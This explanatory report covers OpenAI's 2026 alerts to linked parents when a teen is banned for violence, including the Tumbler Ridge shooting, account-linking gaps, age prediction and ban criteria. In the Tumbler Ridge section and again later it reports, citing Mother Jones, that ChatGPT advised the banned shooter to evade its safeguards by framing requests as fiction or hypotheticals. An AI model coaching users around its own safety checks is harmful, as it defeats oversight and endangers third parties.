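# OpenAI's alerts to parents when a linked teen is banned from ChatGPT for violence

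## The July 2026 change and what led to it

In July 2026, OpenAI began telling parents when it bans their teenager from ChatGPT for breaking its rules on violence. It sends this notice, a violence-ban alert, to a parent or guardian who has linked their ChatGPT account to the teen's. The company's earlier warnings to parents were about signs that a teen was in acute distress or thinking of self-harm.

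OpenAI announced the change twice. It first added a note, dated July 13, above the launch text of its parental controls; the German-site edition of that page is OpenAI's *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025). In the note, OpenAI said it was expanding its safety notifications, which warn parents of serious concerns, to new cases, including bans for violent activity. It called the notifications narrow and said they were not intended for things like fiction, gaming or general anger. Three days later it published a blog post, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), mostly to argue that teenagers should have AI and to present study tools and break reminders. The post covers the alert in two sentences, a paragraph on outside advice and a picture of the screens a parent would see. Neither text gives a start date, but both describe the expansion as under way, so the change can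 be dated only to mid-July.

Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* (July 17, 2026) covered the post's general argument but didn't mention the alert. Engadget reported the alert in its headline, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, and also mentioned a mass shooting in Canada.

### What parents could learn before July 2026

On September 29, 2025, OpenAI released parental controls, which are ChatGPT settings that let a parent manage parts of a teenager's account. To link their accounts, either the parent or the teen sends an invitation and the other accepts. From their own account, the parent can set quiet hours when ChatGPT will not work, switch off voice mode or image generation, stop ChatGPT from saving memories, and keep OpenAI from training its models on the teen's conversations. Linking also turns on stricter limits on content such as graphic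 material and violent roleplay, which only the parent can lift. It does not let the parent read the teen's conversations. If the teen unlinks the accounts, OpenAI tells the parent.

OpenAI bans users under its Usage Policies, a public list of what people may not do with its products. The policies cover threats, harassment, terrorism, violence and weapons development, among other things. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on April 28, describes how the company enforces them. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then read whatever is flagged in context, because software can pick up a worrying phrase and miss the intent behind it. The staff decide whether the user has broken the rules or may actually carry out an act of violence, or whether the conversation is harmless. If they find what OpenAI calls a bannable offense, the company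 tries to cut off access at once.

A ban means permanent loss of the account. OpenAI may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, and the user can appeal. ("Banned" in the July 13 note and "deactivated" in the July 16 post mean the same thing.)

OpenAI has a lower threshold for banning users than for reporting them to the police. It requires an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" before making a police referral, so an account can qualify for a ban but not a referral. Most of the trouble in the Canadian case comes from this difference.

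The parental controls of September 2025 included only one kind of safety notification. If OpenAI's systems detected signs that a teen might be thinking of self-harm, a small team of specially trained people reviewed the situation. If they saw acute distress, OpenAI contacted the parent by email, text message and push alert, unless the parent had opted out. The company accepted from the start that some alerts would be false alarms, and judged that better than staying silent.

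Self-harm was the obvious first risk to address that autumn. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine had sued OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that ChatGPT's conversational warmth had encouraged their son's suicide, according to *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. On September 16, OpenAI announced new parental controls and said it would put teens' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom.

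But OpenAI could still ban a teen for violence without alerting the parent, even if their accounts were linked, when the teen showed no wish to hurt themselves. The company had argued that risking a false alarm was better than staying silent. That reasoning would seem to apply to threats against classmates as well as to self-harm, but OpenAI took another nine and a half months to extend it.

### Tumbler Ridge

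On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five pupils and an education assistant before killing herself. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), published by NPR, reports that around two dozen other people were injured. Engadget's article mistakenly dates the shooting to 2025, the year of the ban.

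OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the attack. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to report the case to the police, according to a letter from O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon. O’Leary wrote that OpenAI banned the account but did not call the police because what it could see at the time did not amount to "credible and imminent planning".

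*Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities. In comments carried by the Canadian site Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI defended its high bar for alerting police, arguing that over-enforcement also does harm because a police visit can be distressing.

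The shooter was 17 when OpenAI banned her, so she was the kind of user whose parents the new alert is meant for. Most reports give her age as 18, her age at the attack, but she turned 18 on August 4, 2025, after the ban. A March 2026 legal claim by the family of a wounded girl also describes her as "then 17", according to Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

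It is less certain what she had typed. The same family's lawyers say the systems flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". In September 2026 the magazine *Mother Jones* published what it said were her conversations, without disclosing its sources. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) summarised the magazine's claim that OpenAI closed her first account because she had asked about mass-killing scenarios at a famous real shopping mall. OpenAI did not respond to the news agency's requests for comment on the magazine's article.

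The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT, because she used a second account. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI discovered it only after her name became public, despite a system meant to catch banned users who come back. As late as April 2026, the public did not know what the account contained or when she had used it, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). The magazine's September article described ChatGPT advising her, on that account, to get around its safeguards by presenting her requests as fictional or hypothetical. If that is accurate, the ban removed one account but left her with a working replacement, and OpenAI had not alerted any adult.

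The Canadian authorities learned of this late. On February 11, the day after the shooting, OpenAI had a previously planned meeting with British Columbia officials. Seek Your Sounds reported that, according to the province, the company did not mention its concerns about the shooter at the meeting, and the next day asked for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. OpenAI describes its approach to the police as proactive.

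Later that month the company publicly confirmed that it had considered a referral in 2025 and decided against it, according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Solomon called the decision "very disturbing" and summoned OpenAI's senior safety staff to Ottawa, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune (2026). They met on February 24. Solomon said he was disappointed that the company had brought no substantial new safety measures, Bloomberg Law reported in *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). Justice minister Sean Fraser said that if changes did not come very quickly, the government would make them itself.

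O'Leary's letter followed two days later. She committed OpenAI to:

- keep strengthening its rules for police referrals, with Canadian input;
- set up direct points of contact with Canadian law enforcement;
- point users in distress to help in their own country or region;
- get better at detecting banned users who open new accounts, and periodically review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag violence.

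She also wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for referrals over "the past several months". A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to see a possible imminent risk, and she said the new criteria would have led it to report the account it banned in June 2025. Her letter came sixteen days after the shooting, so at least some of the changes must have been made before the shooting, and evidently nobody had reviewed the older bans under the new criteria. Solomon seems to have noticed this, and by early March he was asking Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to have the company re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider each for referral to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

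Altman's apology took longer. The local news site Tumbler RidgeLines published it on April 24 in *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026), about a month after he had promised one to the town's mayor and to David Eby, the premier of British Columbia. "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement," Altman wrote of the account banned in June, and he repeated a commitment to work with governments to prevent anything similar. Eby called the apology necessary and "grossly insufficient".

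Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in April. Thirty more people who were at the school sued on September 2, and the British Columbia government has also sued. The September plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the 2025 conversations a credible threat and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the company's public-relations side overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that the executive the plaintiffs blame had any part in the decision, and denied that public relations had played a role.

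The argument throughout is about the police. Neither the February letter nor the April apology contains a proposal to tell parents anything. The closest is O'Leary's offer, near the end of her letter, to work with Canada on best practices, "including unique considerations for youth".

### From the April policy to the July alert

Four days after the apology came out, OpenAI published the post on community safety, writing that "most enforcement actions, including bans for violence, happen directly between OpenAI and the user". In "sensitive cases", the company might contact others who were well placed to help. It named two such exceptions, police referrals and the existing message to parents about acute distress. OpenAI also promised a "trusted contact" feature, which would let an adult user name someone for the company to notify if the user seemed to need support. The post did not mention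 alerting parents whose child had lost an account over violent threats.

Eleven weeks later, OpenAI added such parents to the list, provided they had linked accounts. The April statement can still be true, because most bans for violence may well fall on adults or on teens with no linked parent. Under the April arrangement, OpenAI contacted someone other than the user when its staff saw an emergency. Since July, a ban for violence has been enough reason to tell a linked parent, whether or not violence seems imminent.

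That is a much lower bar, and it sits in the gap into which the June 2025 case fell, where OpenAI was worried enough to close an account and not worried enough to call the police. A message to a parent also avoids most of what the company disliked about over-reporting, since no officer turns up at the door. (It may cause other kinds of distress at home.)

In its July 16 post, OpenAI presented the alert as a way to tell parents about a serious problem without exposing everything the teen had written, and to get families talking and finding help offline. It also argued that teenagers need AI to prepare for adult life and that their access must come with protections suited to their age. Speaking about teen safety in general, Lauren Jonas, the company's head of youth well-being, told Semafor that the principle was "to avoid the mistakes that were made before us" and added that AI is not social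 media. OpenAI did not mention Tumbler Ridge in the July 13 note or the July 16 post.

OpenAI named one outside adviser, Moonshot, a firm that specialises in monitoring and countering online violence. It listed Moonshot among "several experts" it had consulted while developing its parental controls and notifications, and said the aim was to make the interventions thoughtful and help families respond. Engadget wrote that OpenAI had worked with Moonshot to develop the feature, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI's own word, "consulted", supports. OpenAI did not say what Moonshot recommended, or whether the advice changed when alerts go out or what parents read in them. Moonshot's founder, Vidhya Ramalingam, endorsed the alert in the same OpenAI post.

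The link to Tumbler Ridge comes from reporters. Engadget described the alert and then noted that OpenAI had vowed to strengthen its safety protocols after the shooting, but it didn't explicitly connect the two. The connection is plausible because the alert arrived five months after the attack, it concerns bans for violence, and the best-known ban OpenAI had ever made was of a 17-year-old. Still, the only evidence for it is timing and subject matter. OpenAI's stated remedies for the case were the looser referral criteria and the search for repeat accounts. According to O'Leary, a ban like the one of June 2025 would now be referred to the police whether or not a parent heard about it.

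The alert could not have worked in Van Rootselaar's case either. When OpenAI banned her in June 2025, it had no parental controls, so there was no linked parent to tell. By the time it released those controls, she had been an adult for eight weeks. Her family also already knew she was in trouble. Police had come to the home several times over her mental health, most recently in the spring of 2025, and had at one point seized guns there and later returned them. An alert that June would have added the fact that OpenAI had read what she was writing about violence and thought it bad enough to ban her.

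## Which families the alerts can reach

OpenAI can alert a parent to a violence ban only if the parent has an active link to the teen's account when the ban happens. OpenAI removes the link if it thinks the teen is an adult, so it can't alert the parent in that case.

### Setting up the link

The steps below come from OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a help page, as it stood in late November 2026.

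1. The parent or the teen opens the parental controls in ChatGPT's settings and enters the other person's phone number or email address.
2. The other person receives an invitation. A teen gets it as a text or email containing a link, and sometimes also as a notice inside ChatGPT.
3. The other person accepts, using the personal ChatGPT account that belongs to that number or address.
4. Safety notifications switch on by default, though it may take up to a few hours before OpenAI can send one.

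The accounts aren't linked until the third step. Invitations can expire or go to an address that the teen doesn't use for ChatGPT. The sender sees only "Invitation sent" next to the teen's entry, so a parent who never checks back could easily believe the alerts are working.

A parent can link to several teens, but each teen can have only one linked parent or guardian at a time. If the parents live apart, OpenAI will alert one household, and the other will hear about the ban only if someone in the first household passes it on.

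The published steps for linking accounts do not require the adult to prove that they are the teen's parent. Unless OpenAI runs checks it does not describe, a teen could link to an older friend, or perhaps to a spare account of their own. The real parent could not then link until someone removed the first connection.

OpenAI added the warning about a few hours' delay between about August 1 and late October 2026. The earlier version of its help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, did not include it. During that period, OpenAI had to explain why outside testers had received so few alerts. A spokesperson said that linking accounts and activating alerts may take hours, for reasons of security and scale, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

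The delay could matter to a parent who links accounts because something their child said has frightened them, though it shouldn't matter to a family that linked theirs months ago. OpenAI does not explain whether a ban in the first hours after linking leads to a late alert or to none.

### How the link ends

Either the parent or the teen can unlink the accounts at any time, without the other's consent. If the teen unlinks them, OpenAI tells the parent. After the accounts are unlinked, OpenAI sends no safety notifications about the teen's account, and the parent can no longer manage its settings. The parent can send a new invitation, but the teen has to accept it.

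A teen who expects trouble can unlink their account first. Their parent would be told that the accounts were no longer linked, but would hear nothing if OpenAI banned the teen a week later. The unlinking notice gives some warning, since the parent can ask why. But teenagers have plenty of ordinary reasons to unlink, and the notice does little to help the parent tell those from a dangerous one.

The link also ends automatically when ChatGPT identifies the account holder as 18 or older. OpenAI's help page *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* described the process in autumn 2026. ChatGPT notifies the account holder and the linked parent about a week beforehand, then reminds the account holder on or shortly before the day. The teen protections then switch off, the account holder takes over the settings, and the parent stops receiving safety notifications. OpenAI was still introducing these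 automatic changes gradually, so some links may have continued past the teen's eighteenth birthday.

An 18-year-old can choose to link to a parent again. OpenAI does not make clear whether the parent would then get safety notifications, which it describes throughout as a feature for teens. In April, OpenAI promised a trusted-contact feature for adults, but as of late November 2026 the feature covered only serious concerns about suicide. A student who turns 18 in the last year of school therefore loses the violence-ban alert and gets no equivalent.

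ChatGPT can also get the date wrong and end the link too early. The linked parent should still receive the week's warning, but cannot correct the mistake, because OpenAI lets only the teen verify their age. OpenAI advises the parent to talk to the teen about doing so, but a 16-year-old who wants to be free of the parental controls can ignore the request. If the teen verifies their age after the link has ended, the family may have to link the accounts again.

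### Age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI asks users how old they are but does not check every user's age. It uses age prediction, an automated estimate of whether a user is under 18, to catch those whose answer seems wrong. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the company began introducing age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on January 20, 2026, and planned to extend it to the European Union within weeks.

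The January post lists four signals used to estimate a person's age: how long the account has existed, the times of day the person is active, their patterns of use over time and the age they gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, revised after the summer, adds the general topics a person talks about. The estimate can change, so an account may move to the teen version after months in the adult version. When OpenAI is unsure or lacks information, it applies the teen protections.

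Since August 18, 2026, OpenAI has called the teen version ChatGPT for Teens. It is a mode within ordinary ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, and it turns on automatically if a user gives an age in that range or the system estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI already limited what it showed to users it thought were minors before the launch. The new product combined those limits with other features, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes.

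Much of the product is about schoolwork. In Study Mode, ChatGPT asks guiding questions instead of just giving the answer. Teens or parents can schedule hours for it to be on by default, and ChatGPT may steer a teen towards it if they seem to be taking a shortcut with their homework. The product also includes reminders to take breaks and warnings about uploading sensitive images. OpenAI's rules forbid the model from using romantic language with teens, encouraging them to depend on it emotionally, or implying that it has feelings.

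A teen gets these protections whether or not a parent is involved. *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes O'Leary as saying that the idea was to "make sure that this is safe, even if you don't use parental controls". But parents get alerts only if their account is linked to the teen's. Age prediction doesn't give OpenAI a parent's contact details, so if the company correctly works out that an unlinked user is 15 and then bans them for violence, it still sends nothing to a parent.

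Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* (2026) identifies the unlinked account as the simplest loophole in the system. Mark Beare, who heads the security company's consumer business, said teenagers "will look for the seams", though this loophole may take little effort to find because a teen can stay unlinked by doing nothing.

Age prediction can mistake adults for teens and teens for adults, and the two errors have very different consequences for the alerts. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were placed in the teen version early in the rollout. This is annoying for them but has little bearing on violence-ban alerts, because few adults will have a parent linked to their account.

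An adult mistaken for a minor can correct the error through Persona, an outside company that checks ages for OpenAI. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government ID or both. TechRadar reported that frustrated users worried this invaded their privacy.

Users who object can stay in the teen version and keep their account. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on their account.

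Mistaking a teen for an adult does more harm, because it can prevent an alert. At one point the system misclassified minors as adults about 12 percent of the time, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. Around 100 million teens use ChatGPT each week, according to the same article, so a 12 percent error rate could affect millions of them.

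Teens who give their real age are put in the teen version anyway, so the errors matter most for teens who claim to be older. The 12 percent error rate is therefore not the share of all teens who were using the adult version. Among teens who claim to be older, the error rate may be higher than reported, since the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that its adult-registered test accounts never switched to the teen version.

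Verification could make such a mistake permanent. A selfie gives only an estimate of someone's age, so a 17-year-old who looks 20 might pass. Beare told Malwarebytes that a teen who confirms as an adult leaves the teen version entirely. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age, so their later behaviour would not prompt another check.

### How many families have linked their accounts

OpenAI does not appear to have published the number of linked teen accounts, or the share of teens who have one. When ChatGPT for Teens came out, Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, listed this number among the things outsiders did not know. They also wrote, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. They based this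 mainly on experience with social media and gave no figure for ChatGPT.

OpenAI had an opportunity to provide a figure for linked accounts on October 7, 2026, when it released its first report on teen use and published *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. The Reuters story carried by Geo News includes several numbers from the report, but none for linked accounts. Teens spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2 percent used it for more than three hours straight. In nearly half of the teen conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

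For lack of real data, this table uses made-up percentages to show how the conditions would combine if OpenAI banned 1,000 teenagers for violence.

| Condition | Invented share meeting it | Teens remaining |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI bans the teen for violence | – | 1,000 |
| ChatGPT treats the account as a minor's | 90% | 900 |
| A parent has at some point linked to that account | 20% | 180 |
| The link is still active at the time of the ban | 80% | 144 |

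In this example, OpenAI could alert the parents of 144 of the 1,000 teens. The other 856 bans would produce no alert, even if every notification worked perfectly. (The few hours' delay after linking would remove a handful more.)

Each percentage applies only to the teens left by the row above, so the final number is the product of all three, or 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 144. With perfect age prediction, the total would rise to 160. If nobody ever unlinked, it would be 180. If every family with a recognised teen set up a link, it would be 720. Low uptake reduces the total most because the example assumes that only a fifth of families link, and its effect would be smaller if the true figure were much higher. Still, if Torney and Radesky are right about parental controls in general, persuading more families to link would probably increase coverage more than refining the age estimates.

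Even knowing what share of all teens have linked accounts would not tell us what share of violence bans lead to an alert, because the teens OpenAI bans are not a random sample. Worried parents may be especially keen to link accounts, which would raise the share of bans that lead to an alert. But a teen who is planning violence may be especially likely to unlink, lie about their age or open a second account, which would lower it. The link covers only one account, so a ban on a secret second account would not trigger an alert unless OpenAI also traced and banned the linked one. Measuring the share would require OpenAI to publish how many teens it bans for violence and how many of those bans led to a message to a parent.

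### Would the Tumbler Ridge shooter's parent have received an alert?

The shooter was 17 when OpenAI first banned her in June 2025, young enough for an alert, but OpenAI had no parental controls then. If today's system had existed, an alert would have gone out only if ChatGPT treated her account as a minor's and she had an active link to a parent. The parent could then have heard about the ban some weeks before her eighteenth birthday on August 4. A ban on her second account before that birthday would have reached a parent only if she had linked that account too, which seems unlikely because she used it to get around the first ban. After her birthday, the system would have been due to end the link, so a ban on the second account would have triggered no alert.

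## What gets a teen account banned for violence

OpenAI sends a violence-ban alert only after it has banned the teen, so the grounds for a ban are also the grounds for an alert. It has published those grounds in outline, but has not said how serious a conversation must be to lead to a ban.

### What the rules forbid

The current rules are in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20. Under the heading "Protect people", OpenAI lists what nobody may use its services for. Three items matter most here:

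- "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation"
- "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence"
- "weapons development, procurement, or use", whether the weapons are conventional or chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive.

Sexual violence and the promotion of self-harm come under separate items.

The three items are older than the alert. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), the version in force in July 2026, contained them in the same words. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists the changes since then. None is specifically about violence, though the company did clarify its protections for children and teens.

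Those protections include a rule against "underaged sexual or violent roleplay". OpenAI does not explain whether "underaged" describes the user or the characters in the roleplay. If it means the user, a 14-year-old who acts out a sword fight with ChatGPT may be breaking the rules.

All of these rules are about what people use ChatGPT for. A teen who asks for help planning an attack or writing a threat has clearly broken them. It is less clear whether a teen breaks them by confiding that they want to hurt someone and asking for nothing, because they aren't using ChatGPT to do anything violent. OpenAI can still ban that teen, because in the same policies it reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else".

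OpenAI usually responds to problematic content by warning the user or stopping ChatGPT from answering, according to its mid-2026 help page *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. It bans people only in "a very limited set of circumstances", for "egregious behavior". When it chooses a penalty, it considers how severe the violation was, whether the user has broken the rules before and what the law requires, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026.

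For some violations, the user first gets a warning and a chance to correct the problem. In November 2026, OpenAI said that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself mean a user will permanently lose their account. Someone planning an attack probably won't get a warning, because OpenAI wrote in April that it had a "zero-tolerance policy" for using its tools to help commit violence.

### How OpenAI describes the trigger

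Since July, OpenAI has given at least four descriptions of the kind of ban that triggers an alert. One comes from its October 30 post, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

| Text (all 2026) | Reason for the ban | Term for the ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 13 note | "violent activity" | banned |
| OpenAI, July 16 post | "violent threats or acts of violence online" | deactivated |
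| OpenAI, August help page | "conversations relating to acts of violence" | banned |
| OpenAI, October help page | same as August | deactivated |
| Bot Mutiny, on the October 30 post | violating its usage policies on violence | deactivated |
| OpenAI, November help page | same as August | permanently closed |

The July 16 wording is the oddest, because it is unclear what an act of violence online would be. Read literally, it might not cover a teen planning to attack someone at school, though OpenAI can hardly have meant to exclude that. The help pages are clearer that the ban is about what the teen wrote to ChatGPT, but "relating to" is very loose, since an essay on the Battle of the Somme also relates to acts of violence. The real limit is OpenAI's requirement, on the same pages, that the ban fall under its Usage Policies.

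In every version, the alert follows a ban for violence, and a teen can be banned for a conversation without having hurt anyone. A warning or an automated flag isn't enough to trigger the alert, and a parent would not get it if their teen lost an account for running a scam.

The wordings are less clear about offences close to violence. Threats are the easiest of these to classify. The Usage Policies list them with harassment and defamation, separately from violence, but OpenAI's July 16 wording includes violent threats. A threat to stab someone also plainly relates to an act of violence, so it should count under any of the versions.

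It is less clear whether a teen would trigger the alert by using ChatGPT for harassment, such as writing dozens of cruel messages to a classmate, none of which threatens violence. On an older help page about deactivated accounts, OpenAI listed "Violence and self-harm" and "Hate, harassment, and spam" as separate categories of violation. Its November help page on account closures also names harassment separately from facilitating violence. This suggests that a ban for harassment alone would not trigger the alert, but OpenAI has not ruled it out.

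The doubt about weapons could matter more to families. A 16-year-old might ask ChatGPT how to build a gun without mentioning wanting to use it on someone. OpenAI could ban the teen under the weapons item, but it's unclear whether it would count that as a ban for violence. Most parents would want to know either way. The "gun violence activity and planning" that lawyers describe in the Tumbler Ridge case would fit both items.

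### What the alert is not meant to cover

OpenAI said in its July 13 note that the notifications are not intended to cover fiction, gaming, general anger, news discussion, political discussion or abstract questions. It did not repeat this list on its August, October or November help pages, where parents are more likely to look, but nothing suggests that it has withdrawn the list.

"Not intended" describes an aim, and OpenAI has not explained how it carries that out. Because the alert follows a ban, the exclusions can apply mainly when OpenAI decides whether to ban the teen. If the company mistook a horror story for a plan and closed the account, the parent would presumably get an alert, unless someone checked the case again before sending it.

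The exclusion for fiction also seems to conflict with the rule against violent roleplay. The two are compatible if ChatGPT declines to continue a violent roleplay and OpenAI bans accounts only for something worse, which would fit its usual practice of warning or blocking first. Still, a teen reading the rules could not be certain that violent roleplay wouldn't lead to a ban.

However, OpenAI cannot ignore everything that looks like fiction, because a person with real plans could disguise them as a story or an abstract question, as ChatGPT reportedly advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter to do. But if OpenAI reads such chats more suspiciously, it will also suspect more teenagers who are writing stories.

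### From a flagged chat to a ban

OpenAI's April 2026 post gives the fullest public description of how the company handles a case. The post covers users of all ages and predates the alert to parents.

Automated systems make the first selection, using several kinds of tool:

- **Classifiers** are programs trained to sort material into categories, such as threatening and harmless.
- **Reasoning models** are language models that work through a problem in steps before giving an answer.
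- **Hash-matching** compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files.
- **Blocklists** contain items that the company has decided in advance to catch.

Hash-matching could recognise a copy of a known attack video, but it cannot detect a threat that a teenager has just typed in their own words. For that, OpenAI presumably relies mostly on classifiers and reasoning models, which can respond to new wording. People can also report cases to OpenAI, for instance when a teen has shared a chat with them.

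The trained staff who read flagged chats in context also look for relevant patterns in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI limits their access to user information and requires them to work in secure systems.

Reviewers can dismiss a case, find a violation or pass the case on for more detailed human review. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the level of risk against structured criteria and may consult experts in mental health and behaviour. These investigations can lead to a police referral. OpenAI reserves them for a limited set of cases, so many bans for violence probably happen without one.

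Because OpenAI tries to cut off access at once, any appeal comes after the teen has lost the account. According to OpenAI's November help page, the user should appeal through the link in the email about the closure or, if they can't open that email, through a form. They should describe the relevant activity on the account and explain why they think the closure was a mistake. OpenAI does not guarantee to restore the account, but it promises to reverse the penalty if the appeal succeeds.

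OpenAI will not show parents the chats, so a parent who wants to help with the appeal has to rely on what the teen tells them. OpenAI also does not say whether it waits for an appeal before alerting the parent, so the alert may well arrive before anyone has looked at one. It does not say whether it writes to the parent again if the ban turns out to be wrong.

### Two invented chats

Suppose a 15-year-old asks ChatGPT for help with a short story for English class. The narrator is a bullied boy who takes a knife to school but loses his nerve in the corridor. The teen asks ChatGPT to make the boy's fear feel more real and the ending bleaker.

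An automated system might flag this chat because it includes a knife, a school and a grudge. A reviewer who read the whole conversation would also see the assignment, the earlier drafts and the questions about style. OpenAI lists fictional writing first among its exclusions, and the teen has not asked for anything that would help someone carry out an attack.

The story would be more worrying if the victim had the full name of a real classmate, or if the plot followed the layout and timetable of the teen's own school. It would also be more worrying if the teen lost interest in the narrator's feelings and started asking how to get a knife past a teacher in real life. None of these details would prove that the teen planned anything, since young writers often borrow from their own lives, but each would give a reviewer reason to read further.

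Suppose another 15-year-old tells ChatGPT he is going to hurt a boy in his class. He gives the boy's full name and says he will do it on Friday, December 18.

The message names a target and a date, so it is hard to dismiss as general anger or an abstract question. It comes close to the Usage Policies' items on threats and on violence, although he has not asked ChatGPT to do anything. A reviewer would still need to know whether the words were his own. He might be copying a message he received to ask what to do about it, or quoting a play. If the words are his, it matters whether he has returned to the subject over several days, whether he has asked for help with it, and whether he seems to mean a shove in the playground or something much worse. If OpenAI judged the danger imminent and credible, it could also refer him to the police.

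What either teen wrote in other chats could change how a reviewer interprets their words. The story might follow a month of messages about hating one particular boy, for example. OpenAI has developed safety summaries that carry this kind of context from one conversation to another, though they are meant to make ChatGPT's replies more careful, not to decide bans. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so they can get some facts wrong, and a reviewer who relied on a faulty one could misjudge either teen.

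The first chat looks much less likely to lead to a ban than the second. Neither result is certain, because OpenAI does not appear to have published its reviewers' criteria.

### Whether a person reviews every ban

In both examples, a human reviewer reads the chat, as OpenAI's April post describes. The company's help pages for parents have become less definite about whether a person reads it.

On the August 2026 page, OpenAI said that a small team of specially trained reviewers evaluated whether conversations relating to acts of violence "may require account action". The same team looked for signs of acute distress in self-harm cases. A parent would reasonably conclude from the page that a person had examined the chats before the ban.

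By October, OpenAI had rewritten the passage. It wrote that trained reviewers evaluate concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before a notification goes out, and that "Review processes for account deactivations may differ." In November, OpenAI kept that sentence and added before it that notifications related to violence may follow a different review process from the other two kinds.

OpenAI may still have people review these bans. A different process could mean a different team of people. It could also mean that staff review the ban but nobody separately checks the notification, which would make sense because the notification only reports a decision already made. Or software alone may decide some cases. The extra sentence in November may have little to do with bans, because OpenAI added it when it began introducing notifications about ended chats and temporary suspensions.

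The older pages are also unclear on this. In its May 2026 page on content moderation, OpenAI wrote that its team "may review" flagged content, which is less definite than its description from six days earlier, in April. The August page states most clearly that people review conversations about violence in teen accounts, but OpenAI has since replaced it. A parent who gets an alert today can't tell from the help page whether a person read their child's chats before the ban.

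### Why a careful system can still ban the wrong teens

Human review matters because real threats are rare. When a system searches a huge number of chats for a few dangerous ones, even a low error rate means it will wrongly flag many harmless ones. The figures below are invented to illustrate this and are not estimates of OpenAI's performance.

In a hypothetical set of 1 million chats, 10 contain a real threat. The automated system flags 90 percent of the real threats and, wrongly, 0.1 percent of the harmless chats. Reviewers then read every flagged chat. They uphold the flag on 90 percent of those with real threats and, by mistake, on 1 percent of the harmless ones. OpenAI bans the user whenever they uphold a flag.

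| Stage | Real threats | Harmless chats |
|---|---:|---:|
| All chats | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the automated system | 9 | about 1,000 |
| Upheld by reviewers, leading to a ban | about 8 | about 10 |

The automated system correctly clears 99.9 percent of harmless chats, but fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags are for real threats. Even after reviewers remove 99 percent of the false flags, 10 of the roughly 18 resulting bans are of people who posed no threat.

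Working in odds gives the same answer and shows how much each stage contributes. Before any flag, the odds that a given chat contains a real threat are about 1 to 100,000. The system is 900 times as likely to flag a real threat as a harmless chat (90 percent divided by 0.1 percent), so a flag multiplies the odds by 900. Reviewers are 90 times as likely to uphold a real threat as a false flag, so upholding a flag multiplies the odds by another 90. The final odds are 81,000 to 100,000, a probability of about 45 percent.

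Small changes to the invented figures make a large difference. If reviewers wrongly upheld only 0.1 percent of the false flags, there would be 1 mistaken ban instead of 10, and 89 percent of bans would involve a real threat. If instead there were only 1 real threat in the million chats, that share would fall to about 7 percent, even with flagging and review as accurate as before. Without human review, OpenAI would ban about 1,009 people, 9 of whom posed a real threat.

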